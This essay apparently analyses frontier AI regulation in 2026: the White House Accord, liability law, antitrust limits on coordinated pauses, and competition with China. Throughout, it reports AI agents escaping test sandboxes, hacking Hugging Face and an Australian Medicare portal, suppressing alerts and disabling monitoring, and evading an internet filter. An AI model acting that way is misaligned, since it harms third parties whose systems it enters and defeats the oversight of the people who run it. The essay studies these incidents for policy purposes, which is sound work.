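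The code also does not cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's models when Microsoft's customers use them. Smith's proposed law would go further than any of Microsoft's own policies, because it would give cloud providers a way to stop the models they host.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page safety agreement. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the six leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

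The idea for the industry's joint promise on safety came from Zuckerberg. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) cites reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson when the two sat together at a state dinner for China's president. He then spoke to Huang, circulated a draft and got Huang's help in winning over the other guests at the White House lunch. The two supplier chiefs who most firmly rejected an industry-wide slowdown therefore did much to write and promote the promise.

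The accord asks every company that trains and deploys frontier models for four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
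2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports of the internal team and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. It has no penalties or timetable, and courts cannot enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

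The accord goes further than a sign-off at release in one respect, because its controls also apply during training. Its clause on hacking appears to be written with the July breach in mind. But OpenAI did not intend that breach, so a promise to prevent another is useful only if it leads the company to build better controls or an auditor to find weaknesses in the existing ones. The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires a company to tell a victim or a public authority about a failure.

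Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, also attended without signing. Smith considers the accord insufficient. Amazon's reason for not signing is less clear, because the accord calls for little beyond the rigorous testing and strong safeguards that the company's spokesperson had recommended two weeks earlier.

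Critics of the accord object that it lets companies judge their own safety. Engadget reports that one critic told the BBC it lets them "define what counts as safety", and another said people should ignore it as a distraction. The first complaint fits the accord's text well, because an auditor who checks whether controls operate "as intended" has to start from what the company intended. If a lab aims to stop nine in ten escapes and does so, the auditor can report that its controls work, even if the tenth escape reaches someone else's network.

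Zuckerberg replied that the accord is "a start" and not "the only thing that we will ever do", according to Stan. He also called it a significant step that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to several layers of audit. The most persuasive part of this defence is that companies can act sooner than Congress. A company can hire an auditor next month, whereas CityNews reports that Congress has several AI bills before it but no consensus on which ideas should become law. Legislators could also build on the standards that the companies develop.

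That defence is weaker because the accord sets no date by which a company must have an auditor, so outsiders cannot show that a company without one has broken its promise. A deadline would have been very little burden to the signatories if they meant to start at once.

The accord leaves room for binding rules. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Huang signed it two weeks after saying at Dreamforce that no new laws were needed. That sentence doesn't commit him to supporting a law, and it resembles his argument in the spring that regulation was premature. Still, endorsing a set of controls and accepting that the law might one day require them is hard to reconcile with his claim that existing law is enough.

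Politicians in Washington have drawn different conclusions from the document. Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* reports that Senate Republican leader John Thune said the same week that Congress would eventually have to legislate on AI safety.

### Agreement on auditors, disagreement on compulsion

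The table compares the labs' frameworks with the accord and with what Nvidia and Microsoft want.

| | Labs' frameworks | White House Accord | Nvidia's position | Microsoft's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The lab | Each company; the accord names no threshold | The lab | The law, though Smith has not proposed a threshold |
| Who tests | The lab's staff, with outside reviewers in some cases | An internal team and an external auditor | The lab, and auditors it invites | Outside evaluators; Smith looks to government ones |
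| What forces a stop | The lab's own promise, which may depend on its competitors | Nothing, beyond a promise to fix problems | The company's judgment and its fear of liability | A refused approval, if evaluators get that power, or the emergency brake |
| Who may change the rule | The lab; at Anthropic, its board | The companies that made the promise | Nobody needs to, as there is no new rule | Legislators or a regulator |
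| Penalty for breach | None beyond damage to reputation | None | Damages or criminal charges once someone has suffered harm | Unspecified, plus liability for catastrophic harm caused by negligence |

Outside evaluators appear in every column. That is real common ground, since only a few years ago a lab could reasonably have treated its safety tests as private. But the evaluators would have different jobs. Under the accord, an auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intends. Anthropic's reviewers would also criticise the company's reasoning and its estimate of the overall risk. An evaluator under Smith's scheme might have to decide whether the model should be released to the public at all. A company can sincerely support audits of its controls and still oppose letting an evaluator decide on release.

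The companies disagree about what should happen when a lab doesn't want an evaluator or dislikes its findings. Under a voluntary arrangement, the lab can narrow the evaluator's task, choose a more lenient one the next year, or publish the criticism and continue as before. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are also harder to oversee. If she is right, voluntary access will become less adequate over time, because evaluators will need more of a lab's data and staff time to reach any conclusion.

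Binding rules would also make it easier for a lab to keep its promises. If its competitors have the same duty, no company covered by the law gains by ignoring it. A developer abroad might still gain, so the benefit depends on how many of the serious competitors the law covers. A lab can restrain itself without a law, as Meta did when it delayed Muse, but the decision then rests with whoever runs the company at the time.

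However, a law would not solve the problem of how to test a model. Anthropic's staff have better access to Claude than a government evaluator is likely to get, yet they find it difficult to decide whether it has crossed a threshold they wrote themselves. Anthropic clarified its research threshold in April and revised it in July. A statute that copied the February wording would have been out of date within six weeks, and Congress does not amend laws that quickly.

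A binding rule might also make labs less frank. Anthropic's policy commits the company to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms. Its lawyers might advise against this if a regulator could use the admission to block the model. Legislators could limit this problem by punishing concealment much more heavily than disclosure.

They could also set the duty in law and leave the method open. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry already take this form. They call for a lab to make a strong argument that its model is safe enough, but do not list the tests it must run. A statute could require the argument and name the body that judges it. Labs could then improve their tests as often as they liked, but that body would decide whether the argument was good enough.

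"Strong argument" gives the judging body a lot of discretion, which could leave labs and their customers unsure what the standard requires. Smith made the same complaint about Washington's unwritten rules. Published reasons for each decision and a right of appeal would make the standard more predictable as cases accumulated, but the first few labs to go through the process would have little to guide them.

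## Whether existing liability law is enough

Huang's claim that careless labs face "incredible" liability is a prediction about what courts will do. By early December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on whether a lab must pay for a break-in by an agent it was testing. But the break-ins have led to several lawsuits and investigations, which give a fair idea of when a victim would have a good case and when the lab might not be liable.

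### A break-in during a test

A victim would probably start by suing for negligence. The victim would have to show that the lab owed them a duty of care and was careless, and that the carelessness caused a loss of a kind that courts compensate. American judges sometimes test for carelessness by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In a formula from the judge Learned Hand, a defendant is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss.

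The formula seems to count against OpenAI in the Hugging Face breach. According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, the company never confirmed that its "isolated" environment was sealed, although it was running the agents without their usual safeguards. Checking would probably have cost far less than a break-in. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

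OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that California seemed to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His point would help OpenAI if a judge measured care by normal industry practice, but it would also help California argue that the danger was foreseeable, since every major lab had identified it.

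Even a careless lab might not have to pay a hacked company for its losses. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. A hacked company's main costs are staff time, repairs and lost business, so its claim might depend on whether the judge treats altered data as damaged property.

Causation was fairly easy to establish in July, because OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. Establishing it will be harder when several companies are involved. According to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, and blamed a mistake by Irregular, the outside firm running the test. The hacked company might have to sue both Meta and Irregular and let them argue about who should pay.

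The lab also holds most of the evidence, which may be incomplete. According to the Associated Press, Bonta notes in his complaint that OpenAI itself reported in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

Product liability is often easier on victims, because a company that sells a defective product can be liable for injuries even if it was careful. But OpenAI had not sold the unreleased model in the July test to anyone. Courts have also not settled when software counts as a "product", and here too they tend to exclude purely financial losses. Huang's warning, reported by Dina, was about the liability of companies *shipping* unsafe products, so it fits ChatGPT much better than an experiment. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI faces more than 30 lawsuits over a single mass shooting in British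 Columbia from people who blame the chatbot.

An older rule might fit a dangerous test better. Someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with dynamite, can be liable for the harm it causes however careful they were. A court could apply this rule to testing hacking agents with their safeguards off, but that would be a new use of the rule.

Computer-crime law fits the July breach best because it forbids people to enter someone else's system without permission, whether or not they have sold anything. However, the Australian lawyer Blaine Hattie explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove the company's own intent or knowledge, which Hattie expects to be "very difficult" if the agent did something that its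 operator neither directed nor foresaw.

California has partly addressed this problem. Since 1 January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system has been unable to defend itself in the state's civil courts by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that is suing OpenAI over the July breach, relies on this provision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But LASST is suing under a computer-crime statute that covers people who act "knowingly and without permission". Removing one defence does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and a company that believed its sandbox was sealed could reasonably argue that it did not.

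The provision was about six months old when the agents attacked Hugging Face, so one of the better arguments that existing law covers rogue agents depends on a new law about AI.

### The case for relying on liability

Despite these gaps, there is a strong case for leaving the labs to the courts. A court can decide who should pay after harm has happened, whereas whoever writes a detailed safety rule has to guess in advance which safeguards will work. A lab that expects to pay has a reason to find the safeguard that works best, and it is better placed to do so than the victim or the government, because it knows the model and runs the tests.

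Suppose, for example, that a lab's tests carry a 10% chance each year of a break-in that costs the victim $50 million. If the lab always has to pay, its expected bill is $5 million a year. A better sandbox that halves the risk would save it $2.5 million a year, so it should buy one for $2 million, even if nobody in government knows anything about sandboxes.

Liability also doesn't require legislators to define a "frontier" model, and it spares careful start-ups the cost of licences and compulsory audits.

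But the lab pays only if the victim finds out and can prove its case. If that happens half the time, the better sandbox saves the lab $1.25 million a year. It still costs $2 million, so the lab does without it, even though the victims' losses haven't changed.

### The Medicare portal

A case in Australia suggests that victims may not discover a breach by themselves. In June 2026 an OpenAI team asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent read program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

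OpenAI's agent carried out the break-in on 18 June, US time. The company discovered it about 54 days later, around 11 August, and told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, about 30 days after that, on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) counts this as a delay of 84 days. OpenAI then emailed a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. Nine more days passed before the prime minister's office heard about the break-in, so Australian officials added to the delay.

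OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The company now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Wanting to get the facts right is a reasonable excuse for a few days' delay, but a victim with a vulnerable server needs to know about the vulnerability before the full account is ready.

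A victim cannot sue over a break-in it does not know about. OpenAI found this break-in while reviewing billions of old agent runs after the Hugging Face breach. If labs had to pay for every break-in but did not have to report any, they would have less reason to search for them or disclose what they found. Liability therefore works much better alongside a legal duty to notify victims, such as the one Smith proposes, and creating that duty would require a new law.

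The case is also relevant to an argument by Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. He rejects the idea that agents simply "break loose". The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* quotes him as saying that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool. His argument is persuasive for the July incident, because OpenAI had told its agents to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face. It is less persuasive for the Medicare incident, because the agent was supposed to look up some figures.

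Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, wants Australia to prosecute OpenAI. He argues that a lab can prevent such hacks by disconnecting the computer from the internet. His advice would suit the July test, which OpenAI had meant to run offline, but an agent needs a connection to research public statistics online. A court deciding whether OpenAI was careless over Medicare would need to examine how closely the company monitored the agent, and the burden of closer monitoring is harder to judge.

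Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised "legal consequences", and officials considered involving the federal police, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s AI agent couldn’t find the data it wanted*. His government is also planning new legislation for 2027. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* (2026) reports that the options include an offence of "failure to prevent" harm, which would apply if a developer had not taken reasonable preventive measures. That would largely avoid Hattie's problem, because a prosecutor could focus on the company's precautions instead of proving that it intended a break-in. Albanese has also accepted a recommendation to make companies report such incidents.

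### Harm larger than the company

Even if every victim found out and won in court, liability would deter a lab only up to the point where it ran out of money. The numbers here are invented too. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm and the company running it is worth $1 trillion:

- The expected loss to everyone is 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion.
- The company can lose at most its own $1 trillion, so its expected loss is 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

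If a safeguard would remove the risk completely for $30 billion, it would be a bargain for the public, but a company that considers only its own losses would not spend $30 billion to save $10 billion. Even perfect courts would not change that, because shareholders can lose only what they invested, and the other 90% of the expected harm falls on people outside the company.

A large lab could easily pay for a breach like the one at Hugging Face, so this limit doesn't matter there. It becomes very important if Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or if something worse is possible. Huang can consistently regard the limit as unimportant because he thinks the most extreme forecasts are nonsense, but someone who takes those forecasts seriously cannot rely on liability alone.

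One remedy would be to require labs to insure dangerous projects, so that an insurer would set a price before anything went wrong. Full cover for the example above would cost at least $100 billion, which would give the lab a good reason to buy the $30 billion safeguard. But no insurer could pay out $10 trillion, so the law would have to require much less cover and leave victims or taxpayers to bear the remaining losses. Insurance would still be useful, because an insurer would want to inspect the lab's tests before quoting a price. The insurer would then do some of an independent evaluator's work, with its own money at stake.

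Another repair would be for courts to award punitive damages for near misses. These damages are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant, and here they would be based on the catastrophe that the same carelessness might have caused. If careless testing leads to 1,000 minor break-ins for every $10 trillion catastrophe, adding $10 billion to the damages for each break-in would make labs pay for the full risk (1,000 × $10 billion = $10 trillion). A company worth $1 trillion would be bankrupt after 100 break-ins.

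Nobody knows whether the true ratio is 1,000 to one or a million to one, or whether the catastrophe is possible at all. A judge would have to choose between experts' widely differing forecasts. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a break-in cost its victim $1 million, a $10 billion penalty would be 10,000 times the compensation.

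Existing law provides neither fix. A legislature would have to make insurance compulsory, and punitive damages on this scale would need a large change in the law and might still be unconstitutional. So anyone who wants to use liability to deal with catastrophic risk is also asking for new law, though of a different kind from Smith's.

### The lawsuits and investigations of 2026

Labs have faced lawsuits and subpoenas over the break-ins, but no fine or criminal charge had become public by early December. LASST sued OpenAI on 29 September, asking a court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to order changes to how it develops AI. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

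LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI is a weak test case because OpenAI's agents did not hack LASST. The group claims it was harmed by diverting resources to educate regulators and the public about the breach, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. A judge could easily reject that harm as too indirect and never decide whether OpenAI is responsible for its agents.

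California's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November, is a more serious threat. According to Reuters, it is the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta can sue on the public's behalf without showing that the agents hacked his office. He alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing, which would violate the state's unfair competition law. He also calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, which in law means something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

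The fines California is seeking from OpenAI are small for a company of its size. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though most of these incidents may not have been attacks on anyone. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI misled.

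Bonta's other demands could cost OpenAI more. He wants it to surrender any profits from the practices he considers unlawful, and he wants a judge to order it to test its models safely. To enforce that order, the judge would have to decide what safe testing is. California would then have a binding rule on testing, written by a judge and applying only to OpenAI. Its competitors could carry on as before unless someone sued them too.

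The FTC's inquiry covers more of the industry. The agency took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the July breach, and confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and requests records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also plans to question executives under oath.

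The administration cites these powers as a reason not to write new rules. But the FTC enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive practices that harm consumers, and it is hard to call Hugging Face a consumer of the model that attacked it. A deception case would fit the law more easily, because the labs have published many promises about safety. But a lab could protect itself from such a case by promising less, without making its tests any safer.

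If a judgment or settlement made a lab pay a substantial sum for harm done by an agent under test, that would be good evidence for Huang's view, especially if nobody at the lab intended the harm. The dismissal of such a claim because no human knew what the agent was doing would be good evidence against it. A small settlement with no admission of fault would leave the question open.

Hugging Face would be a much better claimant than LASST, because the agents broke into its systems. Tom's Hardware wrote that Hugging Face would probably have sought damages if Nvidia had owned it at the time. Nvidia owns it now, and a company normally keeps its legal claims when its owner changes, so Huang may be able to bring the test case himself, though he would be suing one of Nvidia's customers.

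## Whether a lab will slow down without being made to

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said labs face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", while Huang says any company is free not to ship. Both claims can be true, since a lab that is free to wait may still lose ground to competitors by waiting. Whether a lab slows down voluntarily depends on how much it would lose and whether labs that act recklessly face consequences.

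### Two labs and a penalty

Suppose two equally advanced labs each decide whether to pace or race. In the illustrative payoffs below, Lab A's number comes first, and a higher number is better for the lab receiving it.

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B paces, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Lab A therefore gets 1 more by racing whatever Lab B does, and Lab B faces the same choice. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paced. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and her co-authors described AI safety as this kind of problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Felstead (2026) quotes their paper in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

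Now suppose a lab expects a penalty, *L*, for racing. Racing then yields 4 − *L*, compared with 3 for pacing, if the other lab paces, and 2 − *L*, compared with 1, if the other lab races. The advantage of racing is 1 − *L* in both cases, so pacing is better once *L* exceeds 1. Both labs then pace, and neither incurs the penalty.

*L* is an expected cost, so it depends on both the size of the penalty and the chance of paying it. If a racing lab has a 10% chance of paying, the penalty has to be larger than 10 for *L* to exceed 1.

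In these terms, Huang thinks *L* is already above 1 because courts and customers punish careless labs. The signatories' account makes sense only if *L* is still below 1. Nobody has measured it. A regulator could make penalties more certain, because customers and courts miss some carelessness. For example, it could fine a lab for running a dangerous test in an insecure sandbox even if nothing escaped. But a regulator that had too few inspectors or was too friendly with the labs might add very little to *L*.

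The example also leaves out time. Real labs compete month after month, and one that sees its rival racing can start racing too. A lab that races first then gets 1 more in that round but 1 less in every later round, when both race and get 2 instead of 3. If it expects more than one further round, it does better to keep pacing.

This is a reason to hope that labs could slow down without a law, but they would need to see inside one another's data centres and to expect the contest to continue. A lab that believes it is close to automating AI research may think the next round will decide the contest, which would give it little reason to care about later rounds.

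### The pauses of 2026

Labs stopped some of their work in 2026. The details of the August pauses below come from Axios, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Those for September come from the Press Trust of India, the Associated Press and Reuters.

| Pause | What came before it | Scope | Length | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face breach | Training by trial and reward to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned run of such training | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Meta and SpaceXAI released models on 10 and 12 August |
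| Anthropic, August | Its models' break-ins at three organisations during badly configured tests | Outside tests of hacking skills; its riskier training environments | Several weeks | The same releases; OpenAI had also paused some work |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got past an internet filter on 20 September; the Associated Press cites earlier probing of US government sites | "All other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident that it had more safeguards | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |
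| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | The public release planned for October | Open-ended | The same Google announcement |

SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's lab, also known as xAI. Hindustan Times, 9to5Mac and 9to5Google reported the releases in the last column, which show that OpenAI's rivals did not delay their products to wait for it. The releases don't show what those companies were doing in their training runs, since a model released in August had finished most of its training earlier.

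The pauses are good evidence for Huang's view. A lab can clearly stop despite competition, because OpenAI stopped work on its most valuable models while its rivals kept selling theirs.

But all four decisions came after something had gone wrong, and the two-lab example suggests why. A lab whose agents have just broken into another company can expect lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, so *L* rises and stopping becomes the better choice. Before the break-in, the lab can rely only on its own estimate of the danger. OpenAI trusted its sandbox in July, so its estimate was presumably low.

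OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest thing to an exception. The company found the fault in its own tests and withheld the model from the public, which is what Huang says a lab should do. But by then it had been through a summer of escapes, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what a lab with a clean record would do, since such a lab has not had the same warning.

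In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked every lab to stop its training runs for six months. Felstead writes that tens of thousands of people signed the appeal but no lab paused. He thinks none could be confident the others would follow. The labs may instead have thought their models were safe enough, in which case competition had little to do with their decision.

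The August pauses also required fairly little sacrifice. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. A lab that pauses for two weeks may well refuse to pause for a year, particularly if it would lose the lead by doing so.

### Why an agreement to slow down could be illegal

If a lab loses by slowing down alone, it could try to get its rivals to agree to slow down too. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". It does not apply to a lab that pauses on its own, because there is no agreement.

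Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A few kinds are illegal *per se*, meaning the court does not consider any justification. An agreement between rivals to limit output is a standard example. A joint pause looks similar, since the labs would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

A court might agree to hear the labs' reasons and still reject them. Felstead cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to bad and dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

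The labs could answer that price competition between engineers mainly affects the people who use their buildings, while a failure of frontier AI could harm millions of people who had bought nothing. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to this argument. But a lab's lawyers have to consider that it would take years of litigation to find out, and that the lab would owe damages of three times the loss if the court disagreed.

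The legal risk depends on how the labs design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that would work in four steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it.
3. Other developers hear of the failure and stop work on similar models.
4. Everyone resumes once the danger is under control and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

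The antitrust risk is low if each lab decides for itself whether to stop, and highest if the labs sign a formal contract with each other. Felstead thinks it would be easier to defend an arrangement in which each lab signs separately with the same auditor, and the auditor triggers the pauses, than a contract between labs. Even then, a failed test at one company would keep another company's product off the market.

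A promise alone does not change the payoffs in the two-lab example, so each lab still gains 1 by breaking it. To solve the problem by themselves, the labs would need to check on one another and punish cheating, but a plaintiff would use those inspections and punishments to prove that an unlawful agreement existed.

Other forms of cooperation carry less risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft. A warning about copying does not oblige anyone to produce less. Exchanging warnings about sandbox failures would probably carry similar risk, as long as the labs didn't also agree on when to release their next models.

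Amodei's request is fairly modest. He wants the US government to mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them, and has suggested that it "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). He is right about outside evaluators, since a lab can invite them in without asking anybody, but much less clearly right about the limits on the rate of progress in Amodei's second step.

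Huang calls an exemption unnecessary because he thinks each lab can wait alone. He is correct if *L* is already above 1, and the labs then have nothing to negotiate. If *L* is below 1, a lab that waits alone gets the worst payoff in the table.

A waiver would not be enough either, because it would let the labs make an agreement without giving them a reason to keep it. It also has influential opponents, including the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, since they could use it to collude.

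A binding rule avoids the antitrust problem. If a statute required developers to stop at a certain capability threshold, a lab that stopped would be obeying the law, which Felstead calls "plainly not a conspiracy among competitors". He considers this the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term. Unlike a waiver, a statute could also set the penalty. But Congress would have to choose the threshold, which Anthropic has found difficult even for its own models.

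### The subscribers' lawsuit

Felstead published his warning in June. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* hope to represent paying subscribers across the country, and they want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

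According to the summary of the complaint in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies publicly touted their deal when Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it was published, and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".

These posts are rather weak evidence of an agreement. Someone can agree that the industry should slow down without promising to slow down himself, and Altman's only firm commitment that day was about evaluators, who do not limit what OpenAI can sell.

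The plaintiffs' allegations about private contacts could matter more. They claim that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July, and that OpenAI's global policy chief confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks. Evidence that the group discussed how to secure a sandbox would probably help the companies, but notes about delaying models would be far more damaging.

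The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, even though the subscription price has not gone up. They argue that they are paying the same for a product that will improve more slowly than it would have under competition. If, hypothetically, this made a $20 monthly subscription worth only $18, the overcharge would be $2. Triple damages would be $6 per subscriber per month, or $60 million a month for 10 million subscribers. The real figures would be very hard to establish, because a court would need to know how good the models would have been without the agreement.

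The plaintiffs concede that the effect on products has not appeared yet. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 four days after they sued, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of the month. Both companies had presumably been developing these models since well before September, so the launches don't disprove an agreement. But they make it hard to show that anyone has overpaid so far. The case would be stronger if the labs did slow down together.

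The plaintiffs are close to Huang on one point. They accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety, but object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. Huamani adds that they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A law like the one Smith wants would therefore be consistent with their complaint.

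The court has not yet decided whether the labs broke the law. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its part to private arbitration outside the courts, and the plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge then refused SpaceXAI's request to separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published on 16 November). The court has scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

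Even if the plaintiffs lose, the suit may discourage labs from coordinating. State attorneys general can bring their own antitrust cases, so a promise of leniency from the federal government would not fully protect the companies.

### Whether slowing down would help China

Even if American labs all agreed to slow down, they would still face competitors abroad. Chinese labs that did not slow down would catch up and might eventually build the most powerful systems first. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, and it weakened its own promise to pause for a similar reason.

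How much this matters depends on the length of the slowdown and the size of the lead. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead and Chinese labs keep their present speed. If the Americans stop completely, their lead lasts eight months. If they work at half speed, they lose half a month of it every month, so it lasts sixteen. A two-week pause to repair a sandbox would use up only two weeks of the lead. The argument about China is therefore serious against a long slowdown by one country, but poor against most of the safety rules that suppliers have discussed.

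The Americans might lose their lead more slowly than this if Chinese developers depend partly on training their models on the answers of American ones, because slower American progress would give them less to learn from. Bloomberg's report suggests that the labs take this copying seriously, but it is hard to know how much of China's progress comes from it.

Amodei wants American labs to use their lead over China to be more careful, and he also wants to widen that lead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* points out that he openly aims in his essay to slow China's progress. This makes sense, since a larger lead would let American labs be careful for longer without falling behind.

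The other reply is that China could slow down too. In an essay on AI that designs its own successors, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Nobody has built such a system, and checking on a secret training run in another country would be much harder than inspecting a lab in San Francisco.

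The two replies conflict, because a government that has read that the aim is to keep it behind has little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared Amodei's plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing its guest list. It added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

The payoffs in the two-lab example suggest that two countries could still reach a deal, because each would get 2 if both raced and 3 if neither did. But no court or regulator could impose *L* on both of them. Each would have to deter the other from cheating by threatening to start racing again, which would work only if it could detect cheating in time.

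## Who could stop a lab, and by what means

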